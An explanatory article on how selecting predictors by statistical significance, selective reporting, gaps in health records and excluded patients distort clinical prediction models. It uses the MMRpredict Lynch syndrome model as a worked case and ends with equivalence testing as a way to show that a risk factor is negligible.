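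Even if a study estimated the odds ratio exactly right, at 2, the researchers would drop the risk factor, because the P value would be about 0.18 and the confidence interval would run from about 0.7 to 5.5. That result is about 2.5 times as likely if the true odds ratio is 2 as if it is 1, yet a model without the risk factor assumes an odds ratio of 1.

If the model has no other predictors, it will predict a 10% risk for every patient, including the 40 patients whose real risk is near 16%. A hospital that offers preventive treatment to anyone above 12% would then offer it to nobody, although one patient in five should have been offered it.

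The studies that keep the factor get the risk wrong in the other direction. A positive association is significant only if the estimated odds ratio is above about 2.8, because the logarithm of a smaller one lies within 1.96 standard errors of zero. So every study that keeps the factor with a positive association exaggerates its effect. On average (on the logarithmic scale), these studies report an odds ratio of about 3.8, which gives patients with the factor a predicted risk of about 22%.

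Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If every study reported its estimate, significant or not, the estimates would scatter around the true value of 2. When factors must pass a significance test, a study with the expected 20 events estimates the risk for patients with the factor at 10% if the factor is dropped and at least 19% if it is kept, so it can't reach the correct 16%.

Most studies consider several candidate factors, which makes the selected lists unstable. If studies tested five unrelated factors, each just like this one, they would keep one or two on average. Fewer than one study in 700 would keep all five, and two studies would choose the same set only about 8% of the time, even though the five factors are equally important. Researchers would need about 875 patients and 87 events to have 80% power to detect any given one of them.

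### MMRpredict and its 38 mutation carriers

The same problems occur with real patients. About 3% of people with colorectal cancer have Lynch syndrome, which is caused by an inherited fault in the genes that repair mismatched DNA. These patients may need closer surveillance and more extensive surgery, and relatives who carry the same fault benefit from preventive care. MMRpredict, a model published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2006, estimates the probability that a patient with colorectal cancer carries such a fault.

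The MMRpredict study had data on 870 patients diagnosed before the age of 55, 38 of whom carried a mutation. It screened candidate risk factors one at a time, then selected again from those that remained. It also split ages at 50 instead of using them as numbers. The candidates required at least 37 coefficients, so there was about one *event per variable* (the number of events divided by the number of candidate coefficients).

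To find out how reliable this procedure is, Steyerberg, Uno and colleagues repeated it many times in *Poor performance of clinical prediction models* (2017), whose manuscript had the blunter title *Clinical prediction models cannot be trusted when common modeling approaches are followed*. They had data on 19,866 patients with colorectal cancer whom a commercial laboratory had tested, including 2,051 mutation carriers. From these they drew random samples of 870 patients with 38 carriers, built a model from each sample in the same way as the original, and tested it on patients outside the sample. (They describe 1,000 samples in their methods but count 5,000 in their results.)

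Male sex, one of the predictors in MMRpredict, had an odds ratio of 1.7 in the full data but was non-significant in 79% of the samples. In the other 21%, its average odds ratio was about 3, which exaggerates the effect by more than 100% on the logarithmic scale. The effects of four of the other five predictors were also exaggerated by more than half. The effect of the fifth, having a parent, sibling or child who developed colorectal cancer before 50, was exaggerated by only 6%. It was strong enough to be significant in 88% of samples, so the test filtered out few of its lower estimates.

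The winner's curse may also help explain some of the unusual estimates in the original model. MMRpredict gave an odds ratio of 59 for having a close relative with endometrial cancer. Steyerberg and colleagues found an odds ratio of 2.8 (interval 2.5 to 3.2) in their much larger cohort.

The selected predictors varied greatly from run to run. Of the 5,000 runs, 4,601 produced a usable model, and these models contained 2,174 different sets of predictors. The most common set appeared 70 times, in 1.5% of the usable models, and 1,562 sets appeared only once. Most models had three or four predictors, but the number ranged from one to 11. Someone who saw only one of these models might conclude that its predictors were the important ones and the rest were irrelevant, but a different sample of 870 patients from the same population would usually have led to a different conclusion.

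The models also predicted worse than they seemed to. Steyerberg and colleagues measured *discrimination* with the c statistic, the chance that a model ranks a patient with the event above one without it. Random guessing would give a value of 0.5. The median c statistic was 0.81 in the patients used to build the model, but only 0.74 in new patients. *Calibration*, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, was also poor. The median calibration slope was 0.75 instead of the ideal 1, so high predictions tended to be too high and low ones too low.

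The team then tried a model with nine predictors chosen in earlier research. It combined the family history of each type of cancer into a single score and used ages as numbers. With the same 38 events, its median c statistic in new patients was 0.836. Its predictors included male sex, which the significance tests had excluded in most samples.

Part of the difference between 0.74 and 0.836 comes from how the models handled age rather than from significance testing. When Steyerberg and colleagues fitted the MMRpredict predictors to all 19,866 patients, the c statistic was 0.77 with ages split at 50 and 0.82 with ages kept as numbers, so splitting the ages accounts for a good deal of the difference. The nine-predictor model may also have had an advantage, since the researchers cite the same earlier study as a source for both its predictors and the laboratory's data. Its predictions were still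 too extreme, with a median slope of 0.83. The exaggerated effect of male sex is clearer evidence against significance testing itself, because the researchers compared the same predictor in the samples that kept it and in the full data.

The original developers had tested MMRpredict on new patients, but too few of them carried a mutation to show whether the model worked. Among these 155 patients, 35 of whom were carriers, the c statistic was 0.82, only slightly below the 0.85 in the patients used to build the model. When Steyerberg and colleagues tested their simulated models on samples with 35 events, 95% of the c statistics fell between 0.63 and 0.84, and the calibration slopes ranged from 0.40 to 1.31. Some of these models would have looked good and others nearly useless, partly by luck. In a later comparison on 5,755 patients from 11 cohorts, MMRpredict did worse than both of its competitors.

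More events reduced the problem. With 370 events in the development data, the median c statistic was 0.830 in the original patients and 0.826 in new ones, and the calibration slope was 0.96.

### Why the final table looks more certain than it is

A published model usually comes with a table giving each predictor's coefficient, confidence interval and P value. Heinze, Wallisch and Dunkler (2018) note in *Variable selection* that the theory behind such intervals is well established for a small, fixed set of predictors. If researchers use the data to choose the predictors, the software still calculates the intervals as if the set had been fixed from the start.

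As a result, the P values in the final table are too low and the confidence intervals are often too narrow. A 95% interval may contain the true value much less than 95% of the time. If all 37 candidate coefficients in a study like MMRpredict's were really zero, about two would still pass a test at the 5% level by chance, and the table would list them as significant predictors.

Heinze and Dunkler call it a myth that the reported P value gives the chance of having wrongly selected a predictor. They add that the final table gives no indication of the risk of having wrongly eliminated one. Readers see P values for the retained predictors but no estimates for the dropped ones, which also makes it harder for later researchers to combine the evidence.

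Another myth Heinze and Dunkler describe concerns the number of events per variable. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten, and researchers sometimes remove predictors until they reach it. Suppose the researchers in the 200-patient study, which had 20 events, cut ten candidate predictors to two. They would still have two events per variable, not the ten they might report, because they used the data to judge all ten candidates and set eight of the coefficients to zero. Heinze and Dunkler say the usual recommendations, from five to 15 events per variable, apply only to predictors fixed in advance. They think researchers who select by significance probably need far more, perhaps 50 per candidate, to get roughly stable results.

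### Factors that other factors hide

Univariable screening has another fault, which a larger study would not correct. A factor may seem unrelated to the event when researchers look at it alone, because a second factor hides its effect. Suppose that smoking roughly doubles the odds of a complication, that older patients are at higher risk, and that most of the smokers are young. A study of 1,000 patients might then find this:

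| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 40 of 400 (10%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Older patients | 26 of 100 (26%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |
| All patients | 66 of 500 (13.2%) | 65 of 500 (13.0%) |

In both age groups, smokers are at much higher risk than non-smokers. When the age groups are combined, smokers and non-smokers have almost the same risk, because the smokers tend to be younger. A univariable test would give an odds ratio of 1.02 for smoking, so researchers who screened this way would drop it before considering it alongside age. A model with age alone would then predict a risk of about 17% for an older smoker whose actual risk was 26%.

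If the study had 100,000 patients in the same proportions, the odds ratio would still be 1.02, with an interval from about 0.98 to 1.06. That would be strong evidence of absence, but only of a difference between smokers and non-smokers with all ages combined. The value of smoking as a predictor in a model depends on whether it changes the risk of patients who are alike on the other predictors, which the univariable test does not measure.

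For this reason, Heinze and Dunkler advise against any univariable screening. Backward elimination is better in this respect, because it begins with smoking and age in the same formula, but it can still go wrong in a small study. If age happened to be non-significant and researchers removed it first, the coefficient for smoking would fall towards zero, and they would probably remove smoking next.

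Handorf, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *Variable selection in social-environmental data*, showed how large this effect can be with realistic data. They took 1,000 census variables describing the neighbourhoods of 2,000 men with prostate cancer in Pennsylvania, and invented an outcome that depended equally on ten of the variables. From the sample size and their strict threshold for significance, they expected univariable tests to detect each of the ten in about 40% of 500 simulations. But the ten were correlated, and the tests detected one in 97% of the simulations and never detected two others.

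All ten real variables had a true coefficient of 0.22. When each was tested alone, the coefficient averaged 0.34 for the variable that the tests nearly always found, and 0.09 and 0.03 for the two they never found. Handorf and colleagues also tried methods that consider all the variables together, but these were little better at finding the hidden ones. Their setting was unusually hard because it included 990 irrelevant variables, many of them nearly identical to one another or to the real ones. A clinical study with 20 candidates should have a better chance of finding a hidden factor, unless it screens the factor out first.

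Clinical data can also hide a factor's association with an outcome until the analysis adjusts for other predictors. *A clinical prediction nomogram for hemorrhoid risk in health screening populations* used records of 35,256 adults in Beijing. Triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, did not differ significantly between people who did and didn't develop haemorrhoids (P = 0.107), but they were significantly associated with haemorrhoids after adjustment for the other predictors (hazard ratio 1.05, P < 0.001). Higher uric acid was associated with slightly lower risk when the researchers looked at it alone, but with slightly higher risk after adjustment.

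The researchers knew that their screening might have hidden other factors. They added body mass index, smoking and LDL cholesterol back into the final model one at a time, found that none was significant, and reported "no evidence" of a similar effect. But the hazard ratio for smoking was 1.121 with a P value of 0.660, which implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.67 to 1.87. The check was a good idea, but for smoking it added only weak evidence, which the researchers could easily mistake for proof of no effect.

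### How common the practice is

Statisticians have criticised these methods for decades, and researchers still use them in about half or more of the prediction models that reviewers have examined. Steyerberg and colleagues collected earlier reviews of prediction models in several branches of medicine, and found that between 56% and 86% of the models selected predictors by statistical significance. Heinze and Dunkler looked at every clinical research article in *Transplant International* in 2015. Of the 49 that fitted regression models with several variables, 30 used some form of variable selection. (They print this as 65%, but it is 61%.)

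*Systematic review of variable and functional form selection in Covid-19 prognostic models* (Kammer, Buch and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 181 studies that had built regression models to predict what would happen to patients. The reviewers, from STRATOS, an international group that develops guidance on statistical methods, expected that researchers in a crisis would fall back on the methods they trusted most. They found that more than half of the studies used univariable selection. More than half also cut continuous measurements into categories, as the developers of MMRpredict did with age.

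These studies had a median of 344 patients and 68 events. In a study of that size, a factor that doubled the odds of the event and was present in 20% of patients would be non-significant about four times in ten. If selection requires 50 events per candidate factor, 68 events are enough for only one candidate.

Buch, Kammer and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of statistical model selection techniques used to predict COVID-19*, add that researchers often combined several selection methods without a clear reason. Many of the papers gave confidence intervals for the coefficients, but these generally did not account for the extra uncertainty from selecting the predictors. The papers almost never included the analysis code.

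More recent reviews have found much the same. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models for infection after kidney transplantation*, found that nine of 15 studies selected predictors by univariable P values. The studies had between 77 and 932 patients, and nine had fewer than 20 events per variable. *Evaluation of the Risk Prediction Model for Frailty in Diabetic Patients* found that 12 of 19 studies selected predictors this way. *Methodological Quality of Prognostic Models for Periodontitis* reports that six of 11 studies that built their models from data used univariable screening or a stepwise procedure such as backward elimination. Four avoided univariable screening, and one didn't describe its method well enough to tell.

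Misuse of selection methods may be less common in the most prominent journals. Pressat-Laffouilhère, Jouffroy and colleagues (2021) reviewed these methods in major medical journals and described them in their title as "poorly reported but rarely misused". But MMRpredict appeared in a major journal, so publication in one does not guarantee that risk factors were selected properly.

### Can dropping weak predictors improve a model?

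Statisticians disagree about selecting predictors from the data. *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models*, a plan for a large simulation study, notes that some experts warn against the practice in general, while others are more optimistic if the sample is large and researchers check how stable the selection is.

The best argument for dropping predictors is that every coefficient in a formula has some random error, which makes the predictions less accurate. Heinze and Dunkler accept that removing a very weak predictor can reduce the uncertainty in the remaining coefficients. The model may then predict better without that predictor, even if it has a real effect. If a coefficient's true value is 0.02, estimating it from 20 events could introduce a much larger error than setting it to zero.

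In the 200-patient study, researchers who set the coefficient to zero are always wrong by 0.69, the logarithm of the true odds ratio. If they keep their estimate, they are typically wrong by about 0.52, the standard error. The estimate is poor, but on average it is closer to the truth than zero. For a weaker factor, with a true odds ratio below about 1.7, zero would be closer on average. So in a study this small, researchers would do better to leave out some real risk factors.

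However, researchers don't know the true odds ratio, and a significance test is an unreliable way to tell whether a factor is better kept or dropped. If the true odds ratio is 1.3, dropping the factor whenever it is non-significant roughly halves the average squared error compared with always keeping the estimate. If it is 2, the same rule increases the error by about 80%, which makes it no better than always dropping the factor.

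Whether testing helps therefore depends on how strong the candidates are likely to be, which researchers have to judge from earlier studies and medical knowledge. The argument from variance works fairly well for a long list of speculative candidates, most of which probably have little or no effect, but badly for an established risk factor that happened to have a P value of 0.18 in one hospital's records.

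In *Prognostic Modeling with Logistic Regression Analysis*, Steyerberg, Eijkemans and colleagues (2001) built models of death within 30 days of a heart attack from 23 small subsamples of a large data set, and tested them on a separate part of the data. Models with stepwise selection discriminated less well than models that kept all the available predictors, even when more than half of the predictors had only a chance association with death, which is when dropping predictors ought to help most.

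This evidence comes from one data set on one disease, and heart attack patients have some strong, well-known risk factors that researchers can easily drop by mistake when they rely on a significance test. But keeping every predictor makes the predictions too extreme in small samples. The same study found that shrinkage, which pulls the coefficients towards zero without removing any predictor, improved calibration.

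Selection makes a formula shorter and easier to use, but researchers can also shorten one without significance tests. They can leave out measurements that are expensive or unreliable, or combine related ones into a single score, as the nine-predictor model for Lynch syndrome did with family history. Heinze and Dunkler also dispute that selection makes the analysis simpler, since researchers have to choose a procedure and a threshold, and should then repeat the whole selection on resampled data to see whether it gives the same answer.

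The usual threshold of 0.05 is especially hard to defend. Heinze and Dunkler recommend thresholds of 0.05 or lower only for very large samples, with 100 or more events per variable, and suggest 0.157 as a starting point for prediction models. In the 200-patient study, the factor that doubles the odds would have a p-value above even 0.157 just over half the time.

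## What can be concluded when a finding is missing rather than null?

We can usually conclude very little from a missing finding, meaning a result or measurement that nobody sought, recorded or reported. A null finding comes from a study that looked for the effect, and we can calculate how likely that study was to detect it. When a finding is missing, we have to ask how likely that absence would be if the effect were real. The answer depends on the habits of researchers, journal editors and doctors, which are harder to quantify than a sample size.

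In the imaginary study of 200 patients, a factor that doubled the odds was significant 27% of the time. If researchers running such a study mention smoking only when it is significant, their paper will leave it out 73% of the time if smoking doubles the odds and 95% of the time if it has no effect. The omission therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which would lower the probability that smoking doubles the odds from 50% to 43%. But readers often can't tell whether the researchers had any data on smoking. If half of such studies have none, the ratio rises to 0.89 and the probability falls only to 47%, and if none of them have any, the omission doesn't change the probability.

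### Results that researchers drop or don't publish

Papers often report a rejected factor in only a few words, such as "not significant, removed". Readers then know that the factor was not significant, but they don't know its estimated effect. A meta-analysis, which pools the estimates from several studies, needs both an estimate and a measure of its precision, so it has to leave such a paper out.

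If 20 teams each carry out the 200-patient study and all publish their estimates, the pooled odds ratio will be about 2, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.6 to 2.5. If only the teams with significant results publish an estimate, there will be about five estimates to pool, and the pooled odds ratio will be about 3.8, with an interval from 2.4 to 6.0 that excludes the true value. Pooling worked for the fibrinolytic drug trials because the 19 non-significant trials were included. Without them, pooling would have made an exaggerated estimate look precise.

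*Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* therefore asks for estimates and confidence intervals whether or not the results are significant. A marker is a measurement, often of a protein in the tumour, that may predict how a patient will fare. One REMARK example is a table of survival in 175 patients with advanced ovarian cancer. Ploidy, which describes whether the tumour cells have the normal number of chromosome sets, had a hazard ratio of 0.98, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.44. Tumour grade had a hazard ratio of 1.62, with an interval from 0.89 to 2.94. Neither was significant, but a reader who sees the numbers has much less reason to dismiss grade than ploidy.

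Purely null results are very rare in research on cancer prognostic markers. *Almost all articles on cancer prognostic markers report statistically significant results* (Kyzas, Denaxa-Kyza and Ioannidis, 2007) examined 340 articles included in meta-analyses and another 1,575 published in 2005. The abstract reported at least one significant prognostic effect in 90.6% of the first group and 95.8% of the second. Most of the remaining articles claimed significance for some other analysis, emphasized a non-significant trend, or made excuses for the marker's non-significant result. Only five articles in the first group and 21 in the second reported null results without doing any of these.

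Most marker studies are too small to get significant results so often from a single test. REMARK cites a review of lung cancer markers in which the median study had 120 patients, and an assessment of 331 cancer studies in which only three reported a power calculation. But Kyzas and colleagues counted an article as positive if any marker was significant for any outcome, and a study that tests five unrelated associations with 50% power each has a 97% chance of at least one significant result. So the percentages alone don't prove that researchers hid anything. The comparison with the meta-analyses is stronger evidence, because 25% of the relative risks that were non-significant in the meta-analyses had been reported as significant in the original papers, which had analysed the data differently.

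Kyzas had already tracked the effect of missing results on the evidence for a single marker in *Selective reporting biases in cancer prognostic factor studies* (2005), which examined whether TP53, a protein that suppresses tumours, predicts death from head and neck cancer. The researchers began with published studies indexed under "survival" or "mortality". They then added published studies without those index terms, and finally data obtained from investigators.

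| Data in the pool | Patients | Risk ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Published and indexed, each study's own definitions | 1,364 | 1.38 (1.13 to 1.67) |
| The same studies, standard definitions | 1,364 | 1.27 (1.06 to 1.53) |
| Plus published but not indexed | 2,392 | 1.23 (1.03 to 1.47) |
| Plus data from investigators | 3,388 | 1.16 (0.99 to 1.35) |

The excess risk fell from 38% to 16% as missing results were added. The last row does not prove that TP53 is irrelevant, since the interval still includes a 35% increase. *A systematic review of p53 as a prognostic factor of survival* (2010), which uses the name p53 for the same protein, still found the evidence inconclusive five years later.

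Weak markers often produce null results, which researchers may leave out. *Qualitative and Quantitative Requirements for Assessing Prognostic Markers in Prostate Cancer* tested markers on increasing numbers of tissue samples, up to 12,427. Fifteen of the weak and moderate markers were non-significant with 400 samples, but all fifteen were significant with the full set. One of them, FOXP2, was tested six times on 1,600 samples or fewer, and only the test with 200 samples was significant (P = 0.008). With 400 samples, the P value was 0.41. If six teams had done those tests and published only significant results, readers would have seen the one significant result and none of the five null results.

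Similar selection seems to affect the reported performance of finished models. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, extracted 306,888 values of the c statistic and its confidence limits from the abstracts of medical papers. Researchers often call a model "good" or "excellent" once its c statistic passes 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. If they reported whatever they found, the values should form a smooth curve. Instead, there were too many just above these thresholds and too few just below. The missing values are good evidence of selection because the smooth curve shows roughly how many to expect. White and colleagues found a similar pattern in *PLOS ONE*, a journal that welcomes negative results, so rejection by editors is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some researchers had probably reanalysed their data until the c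 statistic improved.

Whole studies also go missing. White, Parsons and colleagues (2024), in *Planned but ever published*, followed 928 studies on the registry ClinicalTrials.gov that planned to build or test a prediction model. They estimated that 27% had published the model within ten years of starting. Some of the others never finished, and the search may have missed some papers. Because most registered models go unpublished, the absence of a paper is weak evidence that a particular model failed. The published models could still have better results, on average, than the unpublished ones.

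*Early warning of postoperative recurrence in trigeminal neuralgia* (2026), a meta-analysis of models that predict the return of a facial pain disorder after surgery, illustrates how hard it is to identify why poor results are scarce. The c statistics in the patients used to build the models ranged from 0.726 to 0.991, with suspiciously few low values, and the reviewers inferred publication bias. But models from small studies also tend to look better in their own patients than in new ones, as the simulated versions of MMRpredict did, which would produce a similar pattern even if every team had published.

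When a study reports no result for a risk factor, a reader often can't tell whether the researchers left the result out or never looked for it. *Independent Prognostic Factors for Predicting Wound Healing* (Shi, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 studies of venous leg ulcers (open wounds caused by damaged veins). The studies covered 116 factors, 84 of which appeared in only one study each. For each of those 84, the other 29 studies may not have measured the factor, or may have measured it and left it out. The reviewers judged 16 of the studies to be at high risk of bias, most often because of selective reporting.

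Age was one of the few factors with enough published estimates to pool. Shi and colleagues found moderate-certainty evidence of no association between age and healing, based partly on a hazard ratio of 0.99 per year of age (interval 0.97 to 1.0). Readers can check this conclusion because the numbers were published, and it looks too strong. Over a 30-year age difference, the lower limit compounds to a hazard ratio of about 0.40, so the data are compatible with much slower healing in older patients.

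Phil Alderson argued for publishing such numbers in a 2004 *BMJ* editorial that reused Altman and Bland's title. It opened with the plea "We need to report uncertain results and do it clearly". One example was a trial of two programmes to reduce HIV infection. The infection rate ratios compared with the control group were 0.94 (0.60 to 1.45) and 1.00 (0.63 to 1.58), so either programme might have prevented over a third of infections or increased them by about half. A later meta-analysis can use these figures despite their uncertainty.

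Meta-analysts can't recover unpublished estimates, but they can calculate how much those estimates might change their results. *Sensitivity analysis for reporting bias* (2025) offers a method for prognostic markers. It assumes that studies with significant results were more likely to be published, and recalculates the marker's accuracy as the assumed share of published studies varies. If the marker looks useful only when nearly every study is assumed to have been published, its usefulness is doubtful.

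### Predictors that earlier studies left off the list

Researchers who distrust significance tests can choose predictors from earlier research, as Steyerberg's team did for Lynch syndrome. But the earlier studies may have used significance tests themselves, in which case later researchers repeat their omissions. *Statistical model building* (Hafermann, Becher and colleagues, 2021) reports that in reviews of four epidemiology journals, the share of studies relying on earlier knowledge rose from 28% to 50% over ten years.

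Hafermann and colleagues simulated what happens when a researcher relies on earlier studies to choose predictors. They used a model of the difference between a patient's blood pressure at home and in the clinic, with nine true predictors, and added 11 variables that had no effect of their own. Three simulated earlier studies each selected predictors from these 20 candidates. A later researcher then treated a predictor as "known" if one, two or all three studies had selected it. The team repeated this 10,000 times for each setting.

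The table below gives the results of univariable screening at the 5% level. Each cell lists the share of true predictors missed, then the share of false ones accepted.

| Studies that had to agree | 200 patients each | 500 patients each | 2,000 patients each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9%, 28% | 6%, 36% | 1%, 57% |
| Two | 18%, 9% | 10%, 14% | 5%, 33% |
| All three | 35%, 4% | 14%, 9% | 9%, 18% |

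Requiring all three studies to agree makes a predictor's absence from the list much weaker evidence that it isn't real. With 200 patients in each study, on average about three of the nine true predictors were missing from the unanimous list. Based on these averages, absence from that list has a likelihood ratio of 0.36, which would lower a 50% probability that a predictor is real to 27%. If one study is enough to put a predictor on the list, the ratio is 0.13 and the probability would fall to 11%, but the list also contains more false predictors.

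Larger studies missed fewer true predictors but accepted more false ones. Many of the false predictors were correlated with true ones, so they really were associated with blood pressure when tested alone, and a larger sample made those associations easier to detect.

One of the nine "true" predictors, an earlier diagnosis of high blood pressure, had almost no effect, so leaving it out would hardly matter. Backward elimination selected this predictor least often of the nine, so the method's omissions are less serious than they appear. With 2,000 patients per study and all three studies required to agree, it missed an average of 1.1 of the nine true predictors, and this one probably accounts for most of that.

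Univariable screening is much harder to excuse. It usually kept the negligible predictor, which was correlated with sex, the strongest predictor, and it tended to miss the change between two clinic readings, the fifth strongest. When three studies of 200 patients had to agree, screening found all five of the strongest predictors in about 0.1% of runs, compared with 89% for backward elimination. A predictor's absence from the list is therefore fairly good evidence that it isn't strong if the earlier studies used backward elimination, but may mean little if they used screening.

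These simulations were easier than most clinical problems, because the true predictors together explained about three-quarters of the variation in the outcome. Hafermann and colleagues expect selection to be even less certain in models that predict whether an event occurs. But predictions were only modestly worse. With screening in studies of 200 patients, the average squared error was 9% higher when all three studies had to agree than when one was enough.

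An omission may also be hard to correct. If researchers leave a factor off the list of known predictors, the next team may not collect data on it, and then even a very large study can't find its effect. Someone who takes a list from the literature should therefore check whether earlier studies measured the missing factors and how they chose their predictors.

### Blanks in patient records

Hospital records contain only what someone diagnosed, measured or wrote down. A diabetes code appears in a study's data only if a doctor made the diagnosis, someone entered the code, and the researchers have that hospital's records. Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*, point out that patients may receive care at several institutions, so one institution's data can lack critical events. Yet researchers often record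 a missing code as "no diabetes".

The fewer cases the records capture, the weaker a missing diagnosis code is as evidence that a patient doesn't have the disease. Suppose 20% of patients have diabetes. If the records capture 90% of cases, a patient without the code has about a 2% chance of having diabetes. If they capture half, the chance is about 11%.

Suppose that 20% of diabetic patients develop a complication, compared with 10% of the others, which gives an odds ratio of 2.25. If the records miss half of the diabetic patients at random, the group labelled "no diabetes" has a risk of about 11% and the odds ratio falls to 2.0. The loss of power is more serious. In a study of 500 patients, the chance of finding a significant effect of diabetes falls from about 77% to 44%. The researchers might well drop diabetes from the model for having no significant effect, when the problem was that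 half of the diabetic patients were in the wrong group. Even if they keep it, a patient whose diabetes is missing from the records will get a predicted risk of 11% instead of 20%.

Errors like these can matter even when they affect few patients. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) compared a simple automated search of health records with a trusted reference set for a study of pneumonia. The search results were close to the reference set overall, but errors in a minority of cases substantially changed the calculated death rate.

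A missing laboratory result can be informative, because a doctor usually decides whether to order the test based on how ill the patient seems. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 272 types of test in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. After adjusting for age, sex and race, they found that the presence of a test order, without its result, predicted three-year survival for 233 of the tests. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these and less likely for 22. The 22 included cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors at these hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

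If researchers fill in missing test results with normal values, they can treat groups with different risks as the same. In the data Agniel and colleagues report, about a third of the patients had a white blood cell count, and 94.3% of those with a normal result survived. Survival among the untested was about 96.1%, calculated from the paper's figures for tested patients and for all patients.

The time of the test also predicted survival. Patients with a normal count at 4 a.m. had a survival rate of 85.4%, compared with 93.0% for those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night for people who seem well. Among the 174 types of test where the result or the timing improved predictions, timing was the better predictor for 118.

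Researchers can use this information by adding a predictor for whether a doctor ordered the test, but that predictor partly measures the hospital's habits. Agniel and colleagues warn that a model built on such habits might be useful only at the hospitals they studied. If another hospital gives every patient a white cell count on admission, an order there doesn't indicate that anyone is worried.

*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) handles missing values more carefully than a model that replaces them all with normal ones. It uses 39 laboratory measurements, which routine panels rarely include all at once. The researchers trained a neural network to estimate the missing values before making predictions. They recognised that the pattern of missing values might carry clinical information and that some of this information would still reach the prediction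 model, and they ran separate analyses to measure how much it contributed.

### Patients whom the study left out

Some researchers exclude every patient with a missing value, but this changes which patients the model describes. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Patients whom anaesthetists had rated as severely ill had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthiest patients. A study that requires plenty of data on each patient will therefore tend to select sicker patients. In the Boston records, a model built only on patients with a white cell count would be based on a group with a death rate of 7.1%, and would probably overestimate the risk for many patients without a count.

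Published papers often don't make such exclusions clear. *Reporting methods in studies developing prognostic models in cancer* (Mallett, Royston and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 47 articles that presented new models. In 17 of them, the number of eligible patients equalled the number analysed, which suggests that nearly all of these studies had required complete data for entry without saying so. Many of the other articles did not report the numbers clearly enough to tell.

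Models built from randomised trials can have a similar gap. Pajouheshnia, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) note in *When and how to use data from randomised trials* that collecting new data for a model can take a lot of time and money. Existing trial data are therefore attractive, but trials often exclude people who are very old, pregnant or seriously ill with something else. Mallett and colleagues consider trial data unsuitable if the entry criteria are so strict that the model may not generalise to other patients.

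When a study excluded a group, the absence of bad results in that group is not evidence that the model works there. The likelihood ratio is exactly 1, because the study would have had no bad results from that group whether or not the model worked. For example, the original MMRpredict study included only patients under 55, so it could not show how well the model would do in someone diagnosed at 70, however many patients it included.

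The model may still work in older patients. If a risk factor works through the same biology at any age, its effect may carry over well, and doctors can reasonably take that into account. But they would then be relying on biological knowledge, not on the study's results. The phrase "testable but not yet tested" would suit such cases. *Glycyrrhizic Acid Class Compounds in Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy* (2026), a review of liquorice compounds in cancer treatment, reserves it for measurements that researchers could make but have not, and keeps these separate from results that a known study failed to report.

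## How can a study show that a risk factor does not matter?

To show that a risk factor doesn't matter, researchers have to decide how large an effect would matter and then collect enough data to rule out every effect of that size or larger. This often takes thousands of patients.

### How large an effect would matter?

The *equivalence margin* is the largest effect that researchers would treat as negligible. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, advises researchers to justify the margin on practical, clinical or economic grounds before they see the data. If they choose it afterwards, they can widen it until their result fits inside.

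For a prediction model, the margin should depend on what doctors do with the predictions. If patients without a factor have a 10% risk, patients with it have a 12.2% risk at an odds ratio of 1.25 and an 8.2% risk at an odds ratio of 0.8. Neither difference would change these patients' treatment at a hospital that treats everyone above 20%, but the increase to 12.2% would at a hospital that treats everyone above 12%. The people who set the margin therefore need to know the treatment, its side effects and its cost. *Replication of "null results"* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2023) recommends that researchers who know the subject set the margin in a protocol they register before the study.

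Researchers often use a conventional margin. According to Pawel and colleagues, cancer researchers commonly use 1.3 for odds ratios and hazard ratios, while studies that check whether two versions of a drug are equivalent use 1.25 (and its inverse, 0.8). But the same margin can be strict for one measure and lax for another. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments of Machine Learning* gives an example in which a model detects 75% of the ill patients in one group. If the margin of 0.8 to 1.25 applies to the share of ill patients detected, the model counts as equivalent if it detects between 60% and 94% in a second group. If the margin applies to the share missed, the model must miss between 20% and 31%, so it must detect between 69% and 80%.

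Whether an odds ratio falls inside the margin also depends on the units. The cardiometabolic model's odds ratio for blood pressure, 1.019 per millimetre, is well inside 0.8 to 1.25, yet a difference of 40 millimetres doubles the odds. The margin for a measurement like this should refer to a difference that is common between patients. Some researchers use one standard deviation, but *Equivalence testing for linear regression* (2020) warns that they can't treat the standard deviation from their own sample as a known value, because it is an estimate and the test has to allow for its error.

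### Two one-sided tests

Equivalence tests reverse the usual burden of proof (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001, *The Abuse of Power*). Researchers assume that the effect is at least as large as the margin, and claim that it is negligible only if the data contradict this assumption.

To show equivalence with a margin of 0.8 to 1.25, researchers run two tests. The first checks whether the estimate is too low to be plausible if the true odds ratio is 1.25 or more. The second checks whether it is too high to be plausible if the true odds ratio is 0.8 or less. If both P values are below 0.05, they can claim equivalence.

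Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin gives the same answer more quickly. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test is one-sided, and a 90% interval leaves 5% on each side. The risk of a false claim is still at most 5%, because the true odds ratio can't be both above 1.25 and below 0.8.

*Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* (Hoekstra, Monden and colleagues, 2018) compares two trials that show how much this adds to a P value. In one, doctors opened a blocked artery in heart attack patients and, in half of them, also removed the clot. Among the patients whose clot they removed, 347 of 5,033 died, compared with 351 of 5,030 among the others (P = 0.90). In the other trial, doctors looked for hidden cancers with or without an added CT scan. They missed 5 of 19 cancers with the scan and 4 of 14 without it (P = 1).

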